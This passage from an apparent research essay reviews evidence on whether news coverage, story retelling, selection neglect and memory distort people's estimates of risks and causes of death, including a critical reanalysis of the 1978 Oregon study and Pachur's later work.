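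In Isch's data, a homicide received roughly 110 times as much coverage as a death from heart disease. An extra negative word in a headline raises clicks by 2.3 per cent, and even five would raise them by only about 12 per cent. Coverage and clicks are different measures, but gains this small cannot explain a hundredfold difference in coverage. Clicks could have a larger effect by influencing which subjects newspapers cover. Capozza and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Sen and Yildirim, who found that stories with more clicks at first were more likely to get follow-up coverage. If people click on murders more than on heart attacks, that would reinforce newspapers' existing habit of covering murders more.

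### What survives retelling

Many people hear about a hazard from someone who read about it, so they get only the stories that somebody chose to repeat. Bad news is shared more too, as the title of *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* states. Retelling also changes a story's content. Psychologists study this with transmission chains, in which the first person reads something and tells the second, who tells the third, and so on.

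For *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains* (2015), Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier set up 15 chains of up to ten people. The first person in each chain read media articles about the benefits and harms of triclosan, a widely used and controversial antibacterial agent. Each participant then told the next what they knew, in unstructured conversation. In one typical chain, the first person mentioned 30 pieces of information. Of these, 13 reached the second person and three reached the end, all of them distorted. Participants added seven new pieces along the way, two of which reached the end.

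Different chains lost different information. After the first conversation, an average of 53 per cent of the information in one chain's message was missing from another's, and by the tenth position the figure was 87 per cent. The overall tone changed more consistently, becoming increasingly unfavourable to triclosan because participants dropped positive statements faster than negative ones.

Not everyone made the message worse. Most participants amplified the harms, but some amplified the benefits and others left the balance about as they found it. Those who considered triclosan riskier tended to pass on a more negative message, although the correlation was modest, at 0.25. Moussaïd and colleagues also found that people moved towards the message they heard, and described this with a simple equation:

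new view = old view + s × (message − old view)

Here the message's score is the share of its positive and negative statements that are negative, and s is the strength of influence, which they estimated at 0.45. If a listener rates the risk at 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 80 per cent of the statements she hears are negative, her rating rises to 0.4 + 0.45 × (0.8 − 0.4) = 0.58. She then becomes the next speaker, and her message will reflect her new rating.

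In computer simulations of this process, retelling pushed people further in the direction they already leaned. A balanced message became alarming in a worried population and reassuring in an unworried one, and in a neutral population it could become either. To match the experiment, Moussaïd and colleagues had to give their simulated people an average initial rating of 0.65, so the real participants were already somewhat worried about triclosan. Their chains may therefore reflect people's tendency to amplify existing opinions as much as a general preference for bad news.

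Other experiments suggest that people also have a general preference for negative information. *‘A fiction author can do anything, we’re bound by the facts’* describes research in which people recalled more from stories with negative events than from stories with positive ones. People also tended to turn ambiguous events into bad ones as they retold the story.

In *Bad News Has Wings*, Jagiello and Hills (2018) compared how people pass on information about a dreaded hazard, nuclear energy, and a milder one, food additives. They ran seven chains for each hazard, with 154 participants in all. The first person in each chain read four documents that together contained 21 positive and 21 negative statements, then wrote a message for the next person. On average, 74 per cent of the statements in the messages about nuclear energy were negative, compared with 65 per cent for food additives. The share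 of negative statements rose significantly along the nuclear chains but not along the food additive chains.

Jagiello and Hills conclude that messages about dreaded hazards turn negative faster. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because a direct test found no statistically significant difference in the trend between the two topics. Jagiello and Hills acknowledge that the result for nuclear energy could also reflect what participants had heard about it long before the experiment.

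They also tested a correction by splitting each chain into two branches at the sixth person. In one branch that person received only the previous participant's message, and in the other they also received the four balanced documents. With the documents, 20 per cent of the statements in the sixth person's message were distorted, compared with 61 per cent without them, and the message contained more new statements. But in the nuclear chains, the messages written with the documents were still significantly more negative than those of the first participants, and not significantly less negative than those written without them.

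The experiment shows that people can get their facts from balanced documents and still pass on an unbalanced selection. It had only seven nuclear chains, so it could have missed a moderate benefit from such corrections. Participants who knew more about the subject beforehand wrote less negative messages, and negative messages changed their opinions less.

Participants' danger ratings rose by an average of 13 points on a 100-point scale, with no difference between nuclear energy and food additives. Jagiello and Hills did not ask how often harm occurs, so the higher ratings may reflect greater concern, a higher estimate of frequency or both.

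## How readers turn news stories into probabilities

Someone who follows a hazard only through the news sees stories, and has to work back from them to the events. Suppose that N events of some kind happen in a year, that each has a chance r of reaching the news, and that each reported event leads to s stories on average. Then

expected number of stories = N × r × s

so a reader who wants to know N has to divide the number of stories by r × s. If newspapers start to run ten stories about each event instead of one, s is ten times as large, and the reader's estimate of N should not change.

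If each death counts as an event, Isch's article counts give an r × s of 36 articles per death for terrorism and 1/323 for heart disease. Terrorism killed 16 Americans in 2023 and heart disease killed about 680,000. At Isch's rates, those deaths would lead to 576 articles about terrorism and about 2,100 about heart disease. A reader who took articles for deaths would conclude that heart disease kills less than four times as many people as terrorism. It actually killed about 42,500 times as many, so her ratio would be too low by a factor of 36 × 323, or about 11,600.

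People make large errors about causes of death, but not nearly that large, so they must either discount the coverage heavily or rely on something other than the news, such as deaths among people they know. Discounting correctly is difficult because r depends on events that were never reported. A reader who sees one attack fill the newspaper for a week cannot see the heart attacks it left out. If she thinks the newspaper reports one fatal heart attack in ten, when it reports one in a hundred, her estimate of these deaths will be ten times too low.

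### Forgetting what is missing

Selection neglect means treating a filtered sample as if it were unfiltered. Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, points out that newspapers cover terrorist attacks but don't run headlines about days without one. To test whether people allow for such missing information, Enke gave participants at the University of Bonn a task with a known filter. A computer drew six numbers at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants could earn up to €18 for accurately estimating their average. Each participant saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then revealed all the other numbers on the same side of 100 as the guess, and added some from the other side only if it had fewer than three to show. Participants had to answer questions about this rule correctly before they could start.

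In one round, the first number was 150, and the computer then showed 110, 150 and 110. These four numbers average 130. But the two missing numbers had to be below 100, and the possible numbers below 100 average 70, so the best estimate was (150 + 110 + 150 + 110 + 70 + 70) ÷ 6 = 110. A control group that saw a 70 on the screen in place of each missing number gave a median answer of 110. Participants who had to remember the missing numbers themselves gave a median answer of 120.

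Enke measured neglect of the missing numbers on a scale from 0, for the correct answer, to 1, for averaging only the visible numbers. The mean was about 0.5, but few people consistently made half the correction. Of the participants who used a stable method, 87 per cent either solved the problem correctly or ignored the missing numbers completely. Enke classified 150 of the 224 participants in three versions of the task as not even approximately rational, and 51 of those 150 (about 23 per cent of all 224) as ignoring the missing numbers entirely or almost entirely.

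Most participants could do the necessary arithmetic, and almost 80 per cent gave the right answer when Enke asked for the expected average of numbers known to be above 100, or below it. A reminder to pay attention to the numbers the computer had not shown reduced mean neglect from 0.5 to 0.3, and the median from 0.5 to 0.1. Practice rounds that gave participants the correct answers made no difference. Neglect was greater when the visible numbers were harder to average, even though the missing ones were no harder to work out. Enke concludes that for many people the missing numbers never came to mind.

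News readers have a harder problem than Enke's participants did, because editors do not publish their rule for choosing stories. But readers can also draw on knowledge the participants lacked. Most adults know someone with heart disease, and already know that most heart attacks don't get into the newspaper. The experiment shows that some people forget about missing information even when they know the filter and have money at stake. It does not measure how far off news readers' estimates are, because every possible answer in it lay between 50 and 150.

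Selection neglect can make people too optimistic as well as too fearful. In *Everyday Econometricians*, Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2024) found strong selection neglect in an investment game where participants learned from other people's outcomes, and it made them too optimistic. The direction of the error depends on which cases people see. Crime news covers murder disproportionately, while news about start-ups may favour the companies that made their founders rich.

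### Similar memories

A person who answers a question about risk doesn't usually have a pile of newspapers in front of her, so the stories can only influence her answer if she remembers them. Bordalo, Conlon and colleagues (2023), in *Memory and Probability*, model how people estimate probabilities from memories, which may come from their own lives, from conversation or from the media. When somebody thinks about a hypothesis H, such as "the cause of death was a flood",

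chance of recalling a memory = its similarity to H ÷ the summed similarity to H of all memories

The bottom of the fraction represents interference, or competition between memories. Someone trying to recall flood deaths may instead remember a drowning in a swimming pool or a flood that everyone survived. In the model, she searches her memory once for flood deaths and once for deaths from other causes, and discards anything irrelevant. Her estimate for floods is the share of flood deaths among the memories she keeps from both searches.

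Suppose that floods caused 1 per cent of the deaths a reader remembers, and that a flood death and a non-flood death are only a tenth as similar as two flood deaths or two non-flood deaths. When she thinks about floods, she recalls a flood death with probability 0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99), or 9.2 per cent. When she thinks about other causes, she recalls a death from one of them 99.9 per cent of the time. Her estimate is 9.2 ÷ (9.2 + 99.9), or 8.4 per cent, which is about eight times the true share. Her memories are a representative sample, so the error arises because the question brought floods to mind. The model also predicts that people neglect rare causes that the question doesn't name. Someone thinking about "causes other than floods" will recall heart attacks, but probably not botulism.

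Bordalo and colleagues mention that people may hear about more plane crashes than cases of diabetes because of news coverage, but they leave this effect out of their model. We can add it by filling a reader's memory with 576 deaths from terrorism and 2,100 from heart disease, in line with Isch's rates. If we keep the same similarities, the reader will estimate that terrorism causes 43 per cent of the deaths from the two causes. Presumably nobody believes this, so either people do not remember each article as a separate death, or they correct for coverage when they make their estimates.

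The model did well in the laboratory. Participants looked at 40 images that differed in content and sometimes in colour, then estimated the probability that a randomly chosen image had a certain property. Their estimates closely followed what they could recall, and Bordalo and colleagues could make people overestimate or underestimate rare images by changing how similar the images were. In a related experiment, reported in *Memory and Representativeness*, Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues showed people two groups of coloured images. People remembered a colour as more common in one group when it was rarer in the other. However, participants in both experiments were recalling images they had just seen and, unlike news readers, did not have to allow for an editor's selection.

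### Estimating the lethality of Covid

A new risk is harder for this kind of model, because people have few memories of it to count. Bordalo, Burro and colleagues (2025), in *Imagining the Future*, propose that people use memories of other things to imagine it, and judge it more likely the easier it is to imagine. Some people may instead remember an accurate statistic from the news or an expert. If θ is the probability that a person relies on experience instead of the statistic, then

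average estimate = (1 − θ) × statistic + θ × estimate based on experience

If half the population estimates the risk at 0.68 per cent from the statistic and the other half at 10 per cent from experience, the average estimate will be 5.3 per cent.

Three surveys in 2020 asked 4,525 Americans how many out of 1,000 people infected with Covid would die. The median answer was 3.3 per cent and the mean was 8.6 per cent, while scientists at the time put the figure at about 0.68 per cent. Part of the gap may be due to how Bordalo and colleagues averaged each person's answers for several groups. The average may have given people over 70, who were at much greater risk, more weight than their share of the population.

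Covid dominated the news in 2020, when people overestimated its lethality, but coverage cannot easily explain why their estimates differed so much or who overestimated most. The middle half of the estimates ran from 1.2 to 11 per cent. People aged 18 to 30 put their own risk of dying if infected at 8 per cent on average, when it was about 0.01 per cent. People aged 69 and over put theirs at 3.6 per cent, below the true figure of about 4.7 per cent. Those who had been in hospital in the past year for something other than Covid put the fatality rate for the general population at 11.8 per cent, compared with 7.9 per cent among those who had not. The third of people with the highest estimates of how many Americans have red hair put Covid's fatality rate at 12.2 per cent, compared with 7.0 per cent for the third with the lowest.

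Bordalo and colleagues argue that a stay in hospital makes a death from Covid easier to imagine. Less similar troubles, such as poverty or military service, make it harder to imagine because they come to mind instead, and older people remember more of them. The survey data fit this theory, since people who had been through more of these other troubles gave lower estimates. But the researchers developed the theory after seeing the first results, so the surveys are not an independent test of it. They then ran a preregistered experiment on the risk of a severe cyberattack. Prompting people to recall an experience raised their estimates more when the experience was more similar to such an attack. If the researchers are right, the same news report can leave two readers with very different estimates, and may have little effect on the estimate of a reader who is thinking about other troubles.

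### Discounting what is famous

People don't always judge how common something is by how easily it comes to mind. In *Spontaneous Discounting of Availability in Frequency Judgment Tasks*, Oppenheimer (2004) asked people to estimate how common various surnames were. If they had relied only on ease of recall, they should have overestimated how common famous people's surnames were. Instead, they discounted ease of recall for famous names, because of the fame, and for their own surnames. Oppenheimer concludes that people do not use the availability heuristic when they can see another obvious reason why something is easy to recall.

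*The availability heuristic revisited* describes an earlier experiment in which researchers led some participants to believe that something irrelevant was making recall easier, and others that it was making recall harder. Those who thought recall had been made easier gave the lowest frequency estimates, and those who thought it had been made harder gave the highest. The experiment had only 28 students, so it is weak evidence by itself, but its results agree with Oppenheimer's.

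These results are compatible with Enke's. Fame is an obvious explanation for remembering a surname, whereas many of Enke's participants did not think about the missing numbers until they got a hint. Terrorism probably resembles the famous surnames, since people know that an attack dominates the news. Readers may be less likely to discount regular local crime reports, because no single report seems unusually prominent.

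Even a reader who knows she should discount the coverage may not know by how much. If she assumes terrorism gets a hundred times as much coverage per death as heart disease, and corrects for that, she will still be wrong by a factor of more than a hundred. If she ignores the coverage, she has to base her estimate on something else, and it could be too high or too low.

### Printing the base rate beside the story

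Journalists could spare readers this guesswork by reporting how often an event occurs. News reports often combine such base-rate information with individual cases, which communication researchers call exemplars and which may not be representative. Lefevere, De Swert and Walgrave explain in *Effects of popular exemplars in television news* that base-rate information is usually systematic and representative of reality.

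Dolf Zillmann and Hans-Bernd Brosius, who developed the theory of exemplars, thought that audiences judge an issue largely by the cases they see, even when accurate figures appear alongside them. In *Effects of Danger Exemplification on Risk Perception and Protective Behavior*, Zillmann (2020) starts from the premises that dangerous incidents force people to pay attention and enter memory with little or no thought, and that incidents that arouse strong emotions stay in long-term emotional memory.

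Researchers wrote different versions of the same news report to separate the effect of the cases from that of the figures. Gibson and Zillmann used a magazine report on carjacking for *Exaggerated Versus Representative Exemplification in News Reports* (1994). They varied the cases from minimally to extremely distorted and made the base rates either precise or imprecise. *Effects of exemplification in news reports on the perception of social issues* applied the same approach to a report on the minority of American family farmers who were in trouble. One version described only failing farms, another described failing and successful farms in their true proportions, and a third fell in between. Some readers gave their views soon after reading and others after a delay, to test whether any effect lasted.

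Emotion can matter as well as selection. *Effects of Victim Exemplification in Television News on Viewer Perception* (1996) compared television reports on food poisoning and handgun violence that showed no victims, calm victims or highly emotional victims. The highly emotional victims made the problems seem more threatening. Viewers rated how serious each problem was nationally, how likely it was to become a local problem and how likely they were to be at risk themselves, so the ratings covered both concern and perceived likelihood.

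Exemplars have a modest effect across the research. In 26 comparisons with a total of 5,480 participants, messages with exemplars were more persuasive than messages with base rates or without exemplars, by an average of 0.26 on a scale where 0 means no difference. This result measures persuasion, which is different from a change in a frequency estimate. Exemplars seem to affect estimates of how common something is more than they affect personal attitudes, but this evidence is less robust once analysts account for many measurements coming from the same studies.

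Freling, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *When poignant stories outweigh cold hard facts*, combined earlier studies and found that anecdotes were more persuasive than statistics when people were emotionally engaged, but less persuasive when they were not. Engagement tended to be low if the threat was mild, had nothing to do with health or affected other people. Reports of terrorism and murder describe severe threats, so they are among the stories in which an anecdote is most likely to outweigh a printed base rate.

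### Putting terrorism in context

Some scholars doubted that information could do much to reduce fear of terrorism. A Cato Institute paper noted that Americans' concern about it had hardly declined since 2001, and suggested that nothing would stop people who wanted to be afraid. In *Putting Terror in Its Place*, Silverman, Kent and Gelpi (2022) tested whether information could reduce this fear. In May 2019, they had 1,250 Americans read a story about a recent terrorist attack, written like ordinary coverage. A control group read only the story. The other participants also learned how small the risk was and how it compared with other risks. An American's annual chance of dying in a terrorist attack was about 1 in 3.5 million, compared with 1 in 950,000 for drowning in a bathtub and 1 in 8,000 for a car accident.

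Some participants saw the statistics alone, while others also saw an endorsement of them from a Democratic politician, a Republican politician or a senior military officer. Peace Science Digest's *Facts Change Americans’ Beliefs About the Actual Risks of Terrorism* reports that the statistics alone reduced the share who considered terrorism an important priority by 10 percentage points, twice the reduction in the groups that saw an endorsement. Both Republicans and Democrats changed their views, and the change was still present two weeks later. Silverman and colleagues report that fear of terrorism and demand for countering it fell roughly to their levels before the attacks of 11 September 2001.

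The 10-point fall measures a change in how much importance people gave to terrorism as a security and foreign-policy priority. It does not show that their estimates of its frequency were too high, or that the statistics corrected them. Silverman and colleagues write that over 40 per cent of Americans believe they or their relatives are likely to become victims, and call such estimates inflated. But the 2017 Gallup poll they describe in support measured worry rather than estimated likelihood, and found that about 45 per cent were very or somewhat worried that they or a relative would become a victim. Every participant in the experiment read the story, so it cannot show whether reading the story made anyone more concerned.

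The base rate, like the overrepresentation ratio for terrorism, depends on which years are counted. Silverman and colleagues count 3,129 Americans killed by terrorists in the United States from 11 September 2001 to the end of 2018. That is a yearly risk of about 1 in 1.7 million, twice the risk that participants read. If the count starts the day after the 2001 attacks, the number of deaths falls to 240 and the yearly risk to about 1 in 22 million. All of these risks are tiny, so the choice of years makes little difference to whether somebody should be afraid to fly, but it would matter much more for judging whether a reader's numerical estimate is accurate.

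Krause, Gustafson and colleagues (2022) found that longer instruction also reduced the perceived threat. They surveyed students taking university courses on terrorism, people taking open online courses, and members of the public who watched ten-minute video lectures. The more people learned, the smaller they thought the threat was to themselves and to the United States. Control groups did not show this trend. The findings mostly held across 31 classes at 12 universities, and the effect was clearest in the most tightly controlled studies. In an article for Lawfare, the researchers credit the dispassionate setting, which they contrast with emotional media accounts. However, courses also teach other things, such as what terrorists want and how they operate, so the effect cannot be attributed to base rates alone.

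It is harder to say how long a correction lasts outside an experiment. Silverman and colleagues had participants read the statistics once, and warned that this would not produce lasting change without a sustained shift in public discussion. People who follow the news, by contrast, keep seeing new attacks and new victims. Statistics may also be harder to remember than cases. Bordalo, Burro and colleagues cite research by Graeber and others which suggests that experiences are easier to recall because they have more numerous and varied features.

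A vivid scenario can also help people learn a statistic. *Pairing facts with imagined consequences improves pandemic-related risk perception* (2021) describes an experiment in which 735 people imagined a Covid scenario, estimated the risk in their area, and then learned how far off their estimates were. The more the true figure surprised them, the more they changed their view of the risk and their willingness to take part in risky activities. Imagining the scenario beforehand strengthened this effect, and the changes were still present one to three weeks later.

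## Do estimates of causes of death follow the news?

The idea that news coverage distorts people's estimates of death tolls comes largely from one series of experiments in Eugene, Oregon. Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) drew up a list of 41 causes of death for *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*. The causes ranged from smallpox, which had killed nobody in the United States since 1949, to heart disease, which killed about 738,000 people a year. The list also included a few totals, such as all accidents and all disease.

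In the first experiment, 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters compared 106 pairs of causes of death, saying which cause in each pair killed more Americans and how many times more. The students chose correctly 71 per cent of the time and the League members 77 per cent. Both groups were usually right when one cause killed at least twice as many people as the other, but made some very large mistakes. Strokes killed 85 per cent more people than all accidents combined, yet only about a fifth of each group chose stroke, and the students' average answer was that accidents killed 25 times as many. The students also thought that tornadoes killed more people than asthma, which killed about 20 times as many.

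### Two kinds of error

In another experiment, 74 students estimated how many Americans die from each cause in a year, because paired comparisons cannot show which of the two causes a person has misjudged. To give them a sense of scale, the researchers told 40 of them that motor vehicle accidents kill 50,000 people a year, and the other 34 that electrocution kills 1,000. They threw out four students' answers as unreasonably high or low, and averaged the rest.

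The averages contained two biases. One was that, across the whole list, the students overestimated deaths from rare causes and underestimated deaths from common ones. Botulism killed two people a year, but the group given the motor vehicle figure estimated 379 deaths, and only 25,900 from heart disease. People make this kind of error about many uncertain quantities, so news coverage may have nothing to do with it.

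The other bias affected particular causes. Lichtenstein and colleagues drew a curve through the estimates to find the typical answer for a cause of any given frequency, and the estimates for some causes lay far above or below it. The table gives examples from the group that was given the motor vehicle figure.

| Cause | Deaths a year | Average estimate | Estimate ÷ typical answer for a cause that common |
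|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado | 90 | 688 | 1.8 |
| Lightning | 107 | 128 | 0.3 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 | 2.1 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 | 0.3 |
| All accidents | 112,750 | 86,537 | 6.8 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 | 0.5 |

The students' estimate of deaths from homicide was less than half the true figure, although later writers often cite this study as proof that people overestimate homicide. The estimate was high only relative to the curve, because the students underestimated most other common causes even more. They did overestimate deaths from tornadoes, at more than seven times the true figure.

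The two groups of students had different starting figures, but their deviations from the curve had a correlation of 0.91, so the errors were not random. Lichtenstein and colleagues noticed that the causes above the curve tended to be sensational, while most of those below it were "quiet killers" such as diabetes and asthma. Lightning was an exception, but they thought the availability heuristic would produce this general pattern.

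### The link to the newspaper

The researchers then compared the errors with their count of deaths reported in the Eugene Register-Guard. The newspaper had reported no deaths from 19 of the 41 causes. Suicide was more common than homicide, but the newspaper reported 9.6 times as many deaths from homicide as from suicide and gave them 15 times as much space.

The number of deaths the newspaper reported from each cause correlated with the deviations from the curve at 0.59 in one group of students and 0.56 in the other. Another 61 students had rated whether anyone they knew had died from each cause. These ratings correlated with the deviations at only 0.19 in both groups, although they correlated with the estimates themselves at about 0.9. In the original data, then, personal experience was strongly related to the overall ordering of the causes, but newspaper coverage was more closely related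 to the errors about particular ones.

This is suggestive, but a few causes could account for much of it. Motor vehicle accidents and all accidents were the two most overestimated causes relative to the curve and, along with homicide, the most reported. The two are not independent, because the second includes the first. Lichtenstein and colleagues pointed out that young people are more likely to know somebody who died in a car accident than somebody who died of a stroke, so the students could have overestimated car accidents even without newspaper coverage.

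If the students were relying on vivid examples from the news, a warning might have helped them. The researchers told 30 students that publicity, vividness and memorability mislead people, and asked them not to let these things affect their answers. Across 31 pairs of causes, these students did best on 10, an unwarned group on 12 and the students from the first experiment on 9. In a second attempt, students saw 19 pairs that earlier students had badly misjudged, along with the earlier average answers, and tried to improve on those answers. Those who also read an explanation of the likely sources of error succeeded 53.8 per cent of the time, compared with 52.4 per cent for those who did not.

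Lichtenstein and colleagues took the warning's failure as a sign that the bias is hard to remove. But the warning would also have failed if coverage had not caused the errors.

### Comparing ranks in three countries

The 1978 study never tested statistically whether people misjudged dramatic and quiet causes differently. Pachur did in 2024, and looked for other studies that measured both estimates and media coverage for at least half of the same causes. Only two of 816 articles qualified. In *Judgments of Risk Frequencies*, Hertwig, Pachur and Kurzenhäuser (2005) asked 45 people to estimate deaths in Germany and counted how often German newspapers mentioned each cause. In *How Do People Judge Risks*, Pachur, Hertwig and Steinmann (2012) asked 85 students in Basel to estimate deaths in Switzerland and to count the cases they could recall from the media. For the 74 Oregon students in the 1978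 study, the main measure of coverage was other students' ratings of how often they had heard about each cause of death in the media.

These measures of coverage have different units, so Pachur converted everything to ranks. Starting from the least common cause,

relative rank = (rank − 1) ÷ (number of causes − 1)

so the least common cause scores 0 and the most common scores 1. The distortion in coverage is a cause's relative rank in the media minus its relative rank in the death records. The distortion in people's estimates is calculated in the same way.

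Tornadoes were the tenth least common of the 41 causes in the American death records, which gives them a relative rank of 9 ÷ 40, or 0.225. They ranked 0.65 in the Oregon students' ratings of media coverage, which is 0.425 too high, and about 0.35 in the estimates of deaths, which is about 0.125 too high. In the Swiss data, tornadoes ranked 0.55 too high in media coverage but 0.275 too low in the estimates. The Swiss students recalled an average of 14 tornado deaths from the media, but their median estimate of the yearly Swiss toll was zero. They evidently did not treat what they had seen in the media as a sample of deaths in Switzerland.

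Pachur classified 22 of the causes as dramatic and 17 as undramatic, and compared the two groups after allowing for how common each cause was. In the three datasets combined, dramatic causes ranked 0.256 too high in media coverage relative to undramatic ones (95 per cent interval 0.154 to 0.358), or about ten places in a list of 41. In people's estimates, they ranked only 0.032 too high (−0.029 to 0.093), or just over one place. The estimates were clearly skewed towards dramatic causes only in the Oregon data.

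### How strong is the evidence against a link?

To find out whether the data count against an effect or merely fail to settle the matter, Pachur calculated Bayes factors:

Bayes factor = probability of the data if there is an effect ÷ probability of the data if there is none

A Bayes factor of 1 is evidence neither for nor against an effect. On the paper's scale, 3 to 10 is moderate evidence for an effect, 10 to 30 is strong and anything higher is very strong. Below 1 the scale is reversed, so 1/3 to 1/10 is moderate evidence against an effect and 1/10 to 1/30 is strong.

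The Bayes factor for a difference between people's estimates for dramatic and undramatic causes was 8.2 in Oregon, about 0.22 in both Germany and Switzerland, and 0.14 overall, where values above 1 favor a difference. The founding study's best-known conclusion therefore has only moderate support even in its own data. Pachur also tested directly whether a cause's media rank predicted its rank in the estimates, after allowing for its actual rank. The overall Bayes factor was 0.17, so the data were about six times as probable without a link as with one. Pachur calls this "strong evidence" against a link, but 0.17 is only moderate evidence on the paper's own scale.

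A reader who was 80 per cent confident of a link before seeing these data gave it odds of 4 to 1. Multiplying those odds by 0.17 gives 0.68 to 1, or a probability of about 40 per cent. The reader should now be much less confident of a link, but not certain that the news has no influence.

The number of deaths people could recall from their own social circles did much better. Its Bayes factor was about 120, which would raise a sceptic's confidence in the idea from 10 per cent to about 93 per cent.

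### Weaknesses of the reanalysis

With three datasets and about 40 causes, this analysis could easily miss a modest effect. The interval for the estimates reaches 0.093, which is nearly four places in the list and more than a third of the skew in coverage. The data therefore rule out that people simply copy the media's ranking, but not that coverage shifts their estimates slightly toward it.

Pachur reports results for eight more datasets that contain estimates but no measure of coverage, including three from Armantier's experiment and one with 462 participants. None provides even moderate evidence that people overestimate dramatic causes relative to undramatic ones. Most are American, so differences between Americans and Europeans probably don't fully explain why the two later studies differ from Oregon.

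Taken together, though, the 11 datasets are less clear than the original three. The gap between dramatic and undramatic causes rises to 0.051, with an interval from −0.005 to 0.107. Replacing the two categories with 250 people's ratings of how dramatic each cause is gives an effect of 0.034, with an interval from 0.007 to 0.062, which excludes zero. The Bayes factors, at 0.40 and 0.67, still favour no effect, but both are inconclusive. People's estimates may therefore be slightly skewed towards dramatic causes. The ratings effect is about a quarter of the corresponding effect in media coverage, which was 0.145 in the three main datasets. The paper's subtitle, "Biased media, but unbiased minds", is too strong for these results.

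The classification of causes is a problem for the Oregon result in particular. Pachur relied on remarks in the 1978 study and in Combs and Slovic's 1979 paper to classify the causes, and some of those remarks described the findings. The 1978 study called diabetes and asthma quiet killers in a passage about causes that people had underestimated. Using that passage to classify them as undramatic makes it more likely that undramatic causes will appear underestimated in the same data. The separate ratings of drama avoid this circularity and gave a similar Bayes factor for Oregon, 6.2, so the circularity cannot explain the whole result.

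Ranks can also hide very large errors. Heart disease killed about 24,000 people a year in Switzerland, but the students' median estimate was 1,000. That estimate was too low by a factor of 24, yet it put heart disease only one and a half places too low in the ranking. Ignoring such errors is partly the purpose of using ranks, because the students underestimated most common causes, whether dramatic or not. But if coverage doubled people's estimates for some causes without changing their order, ranks would not show it.

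Pachur replies that the method was sensitive enough to find a difference in the Oregon data. The obvious alternative, taking logarithms of the numbers, does not work for causes with zero deaths, and both European datasets include several such causes.

Ties in the ranking can mislead too. Pachur and colleagues suggest that media coverage may have led the Swiss students to overestimate homicide, which was 15th by number of deaths and fourth in media recall. They write that the students' estimates made it the eighth most frequent cause, but that rank counts all causes with the same estimate as one. If each cause is counted separately, homicide ties with five others for 14th to 19th place, so the students did not overestimate its rank. Their median estimate of 50 deaths a year was also below the true figure of about 67.

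These analyses all average across participants. Pachur notes that the German and Swiss studies reached similar conclusions when they analysed each person's estimates separately, but individual answers from the Oregon study are not available. More importantly, none of the three studies compared people who follow a lot of news with people who follow little, so a strong effect on a few heavy viewers might not show up in the averages.

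The Swiss measure of coverage also includes deaths in films and novels, and deaths in other countries. Students have good reason to ignore these when estimating how many people die in Switzerland.

### Deaths among people one knows

A social-circle sample is the set of cases a person can recall among relatives, friends and acquaintances. Someone using it to decide whether more people die of breast cancer or of leukaemia would count the deaths she remembers from each and choose the cause with more.

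Deaths among acquaintances are generally a better guide to death tolls than media coverage is. Social-circle ranks matched the death records at least as closely as media ranks did in all three datasets, and much more closely in the Oregon and Swiss data. Pachur found no sign that people disproportionately recalled dramatic deaths in their circles. This may be because, as Hertwig and colleagues suggest, a death in the family is rare and important enough for people to remember whatever the cause. Someone who relies on such deaths will still misjudge rare causes, since nobody knows enough people to estimate how common they are, but the errors will not systematically favour the causes that editors prefer to cover.

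The Swiss data provide the most direct evidence, because the same people supplied both the estimates and the recalled cases. Across the 41 causes, the estimates had a correlation of 0.87 with the number of deaths recalled from social circles, compared with 0.38 for the number recalled from the media. The first correlation is high partly because common causes kill more acquaintances and also receive higher estimates. After Pachur and colleagues allowed for the actual death tolls, it fell to 0.50. For individual participants it averaged only 0.19, so one person's recollections predict little of that person's errors.

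In Oregon and Germany, the researchers collected social-circle data from one group of students and estimates from another. The results therefore show only that causes of death many students have encountered among people they know are also ones other students consider common, not that anyone made their estimates by counting acquaintances.

Hertwig and colleagues also tested the idea that people absorb a rough sense of how common each cause is from everything they encounter, and that their estimates shrink towards the middle because this knowledge is imprecise. They used each theory to predict what share of people would choose each cause in a pair. Across 736 pairs of causes of death, cancers and infections, predictions based on social-circle recall and on this rough general knowledge were both typically off by about 20 percentage points. Predictions based on how easily people process the name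 of a risk, measured mainly by newspaper mentions, were off by about 27 points.

The two leading theories are hard to separate because social-circle deaths and actual deaths are closely correlated. When people compared types of cancer, newspaper mentions predicted their choices at least as well as social-circle recall did. Most people have no personal experience of most cancers, so participants may have had only a vague sense of which ones they had heard of more often. The evidence for social-circle recall is still stronger than the evidence for news coverage, but it is correlational, and no experiment has changed what participants could recall about their acquaintances.

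Coverage could still affect how people feel about a risk, and Pachur leaves open whether it influences concern. The Swiss students also said how much the government should spend to prevent one death from each cause. Their median answer was 200,000 francs for a death from cancer and 25,000 for one from heart disease. The amounts correlated at 0.82 with the dread each cause aroused, but at only 0.26 with the number of cases the students recalled from the media. Dread clearly matters more here than the number of media cases, although a few vivid reports could arouse dread without adding much to that number.

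### Events that have killed nobody

None of this evidence concerns catastrophic risk. Lichtenstein and colleagues deliberately left out unfamiliar causes of death and those whose tolls vary greatly from year to year, and the later studies used the same list. Floods were the closest thing to a catastrophe on that list, and a small panel of raters estimated that a fatal flood killed fewer than six people on average.

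Even for ordinary risks, people often cannot tell which of two causes kills more people by recalling deaths in their social circle. In the Swiss study, such recall favoured one cause in only 29 per cent of the pairs. When it favoured neither, the student usually knew nobody who had died of either cause. In the other 71 per cent of pairs, the cases that students recalled from the media predicted their choices no better than chance. Their dread of the two causes did somewhat better, predicting 65 per cent of the choices it could be applied to. The students seem to have fallen back on their feelings about a risk rather than on a count of deaths in the news.

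Nobody knows someone who died in an event that has never happened. Knowing about deaths in their social circle may protect people's estimates of homicide from the news, but it cannot protect their estimates of nuclear war. The Swiss results suggest that people might rely on dread instead, but the students were choosing between familiar causes such as drowning and asthma. Lichtenstein and colleagues suspected that vividness would distort judgment even more for hazards without adequate statistics, such as nuclear waste disposal and recombinant DNA research, but they did not ask participants about either.

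## Why small probabilities are misjudged even without news

The Oregon students who put deaths from botulism far too high put deaths from heart disease far too low. Rescaling, the pull of uncertain estimates toward a middle value, would produce both errors even in a country without newspapers. Someone with only a vague idea of how common a thing is combines that idea with a general sense of how common such things tend to be, and the mixture lands between the two. In the version that psychologists have fitted to people's guesses about populations,

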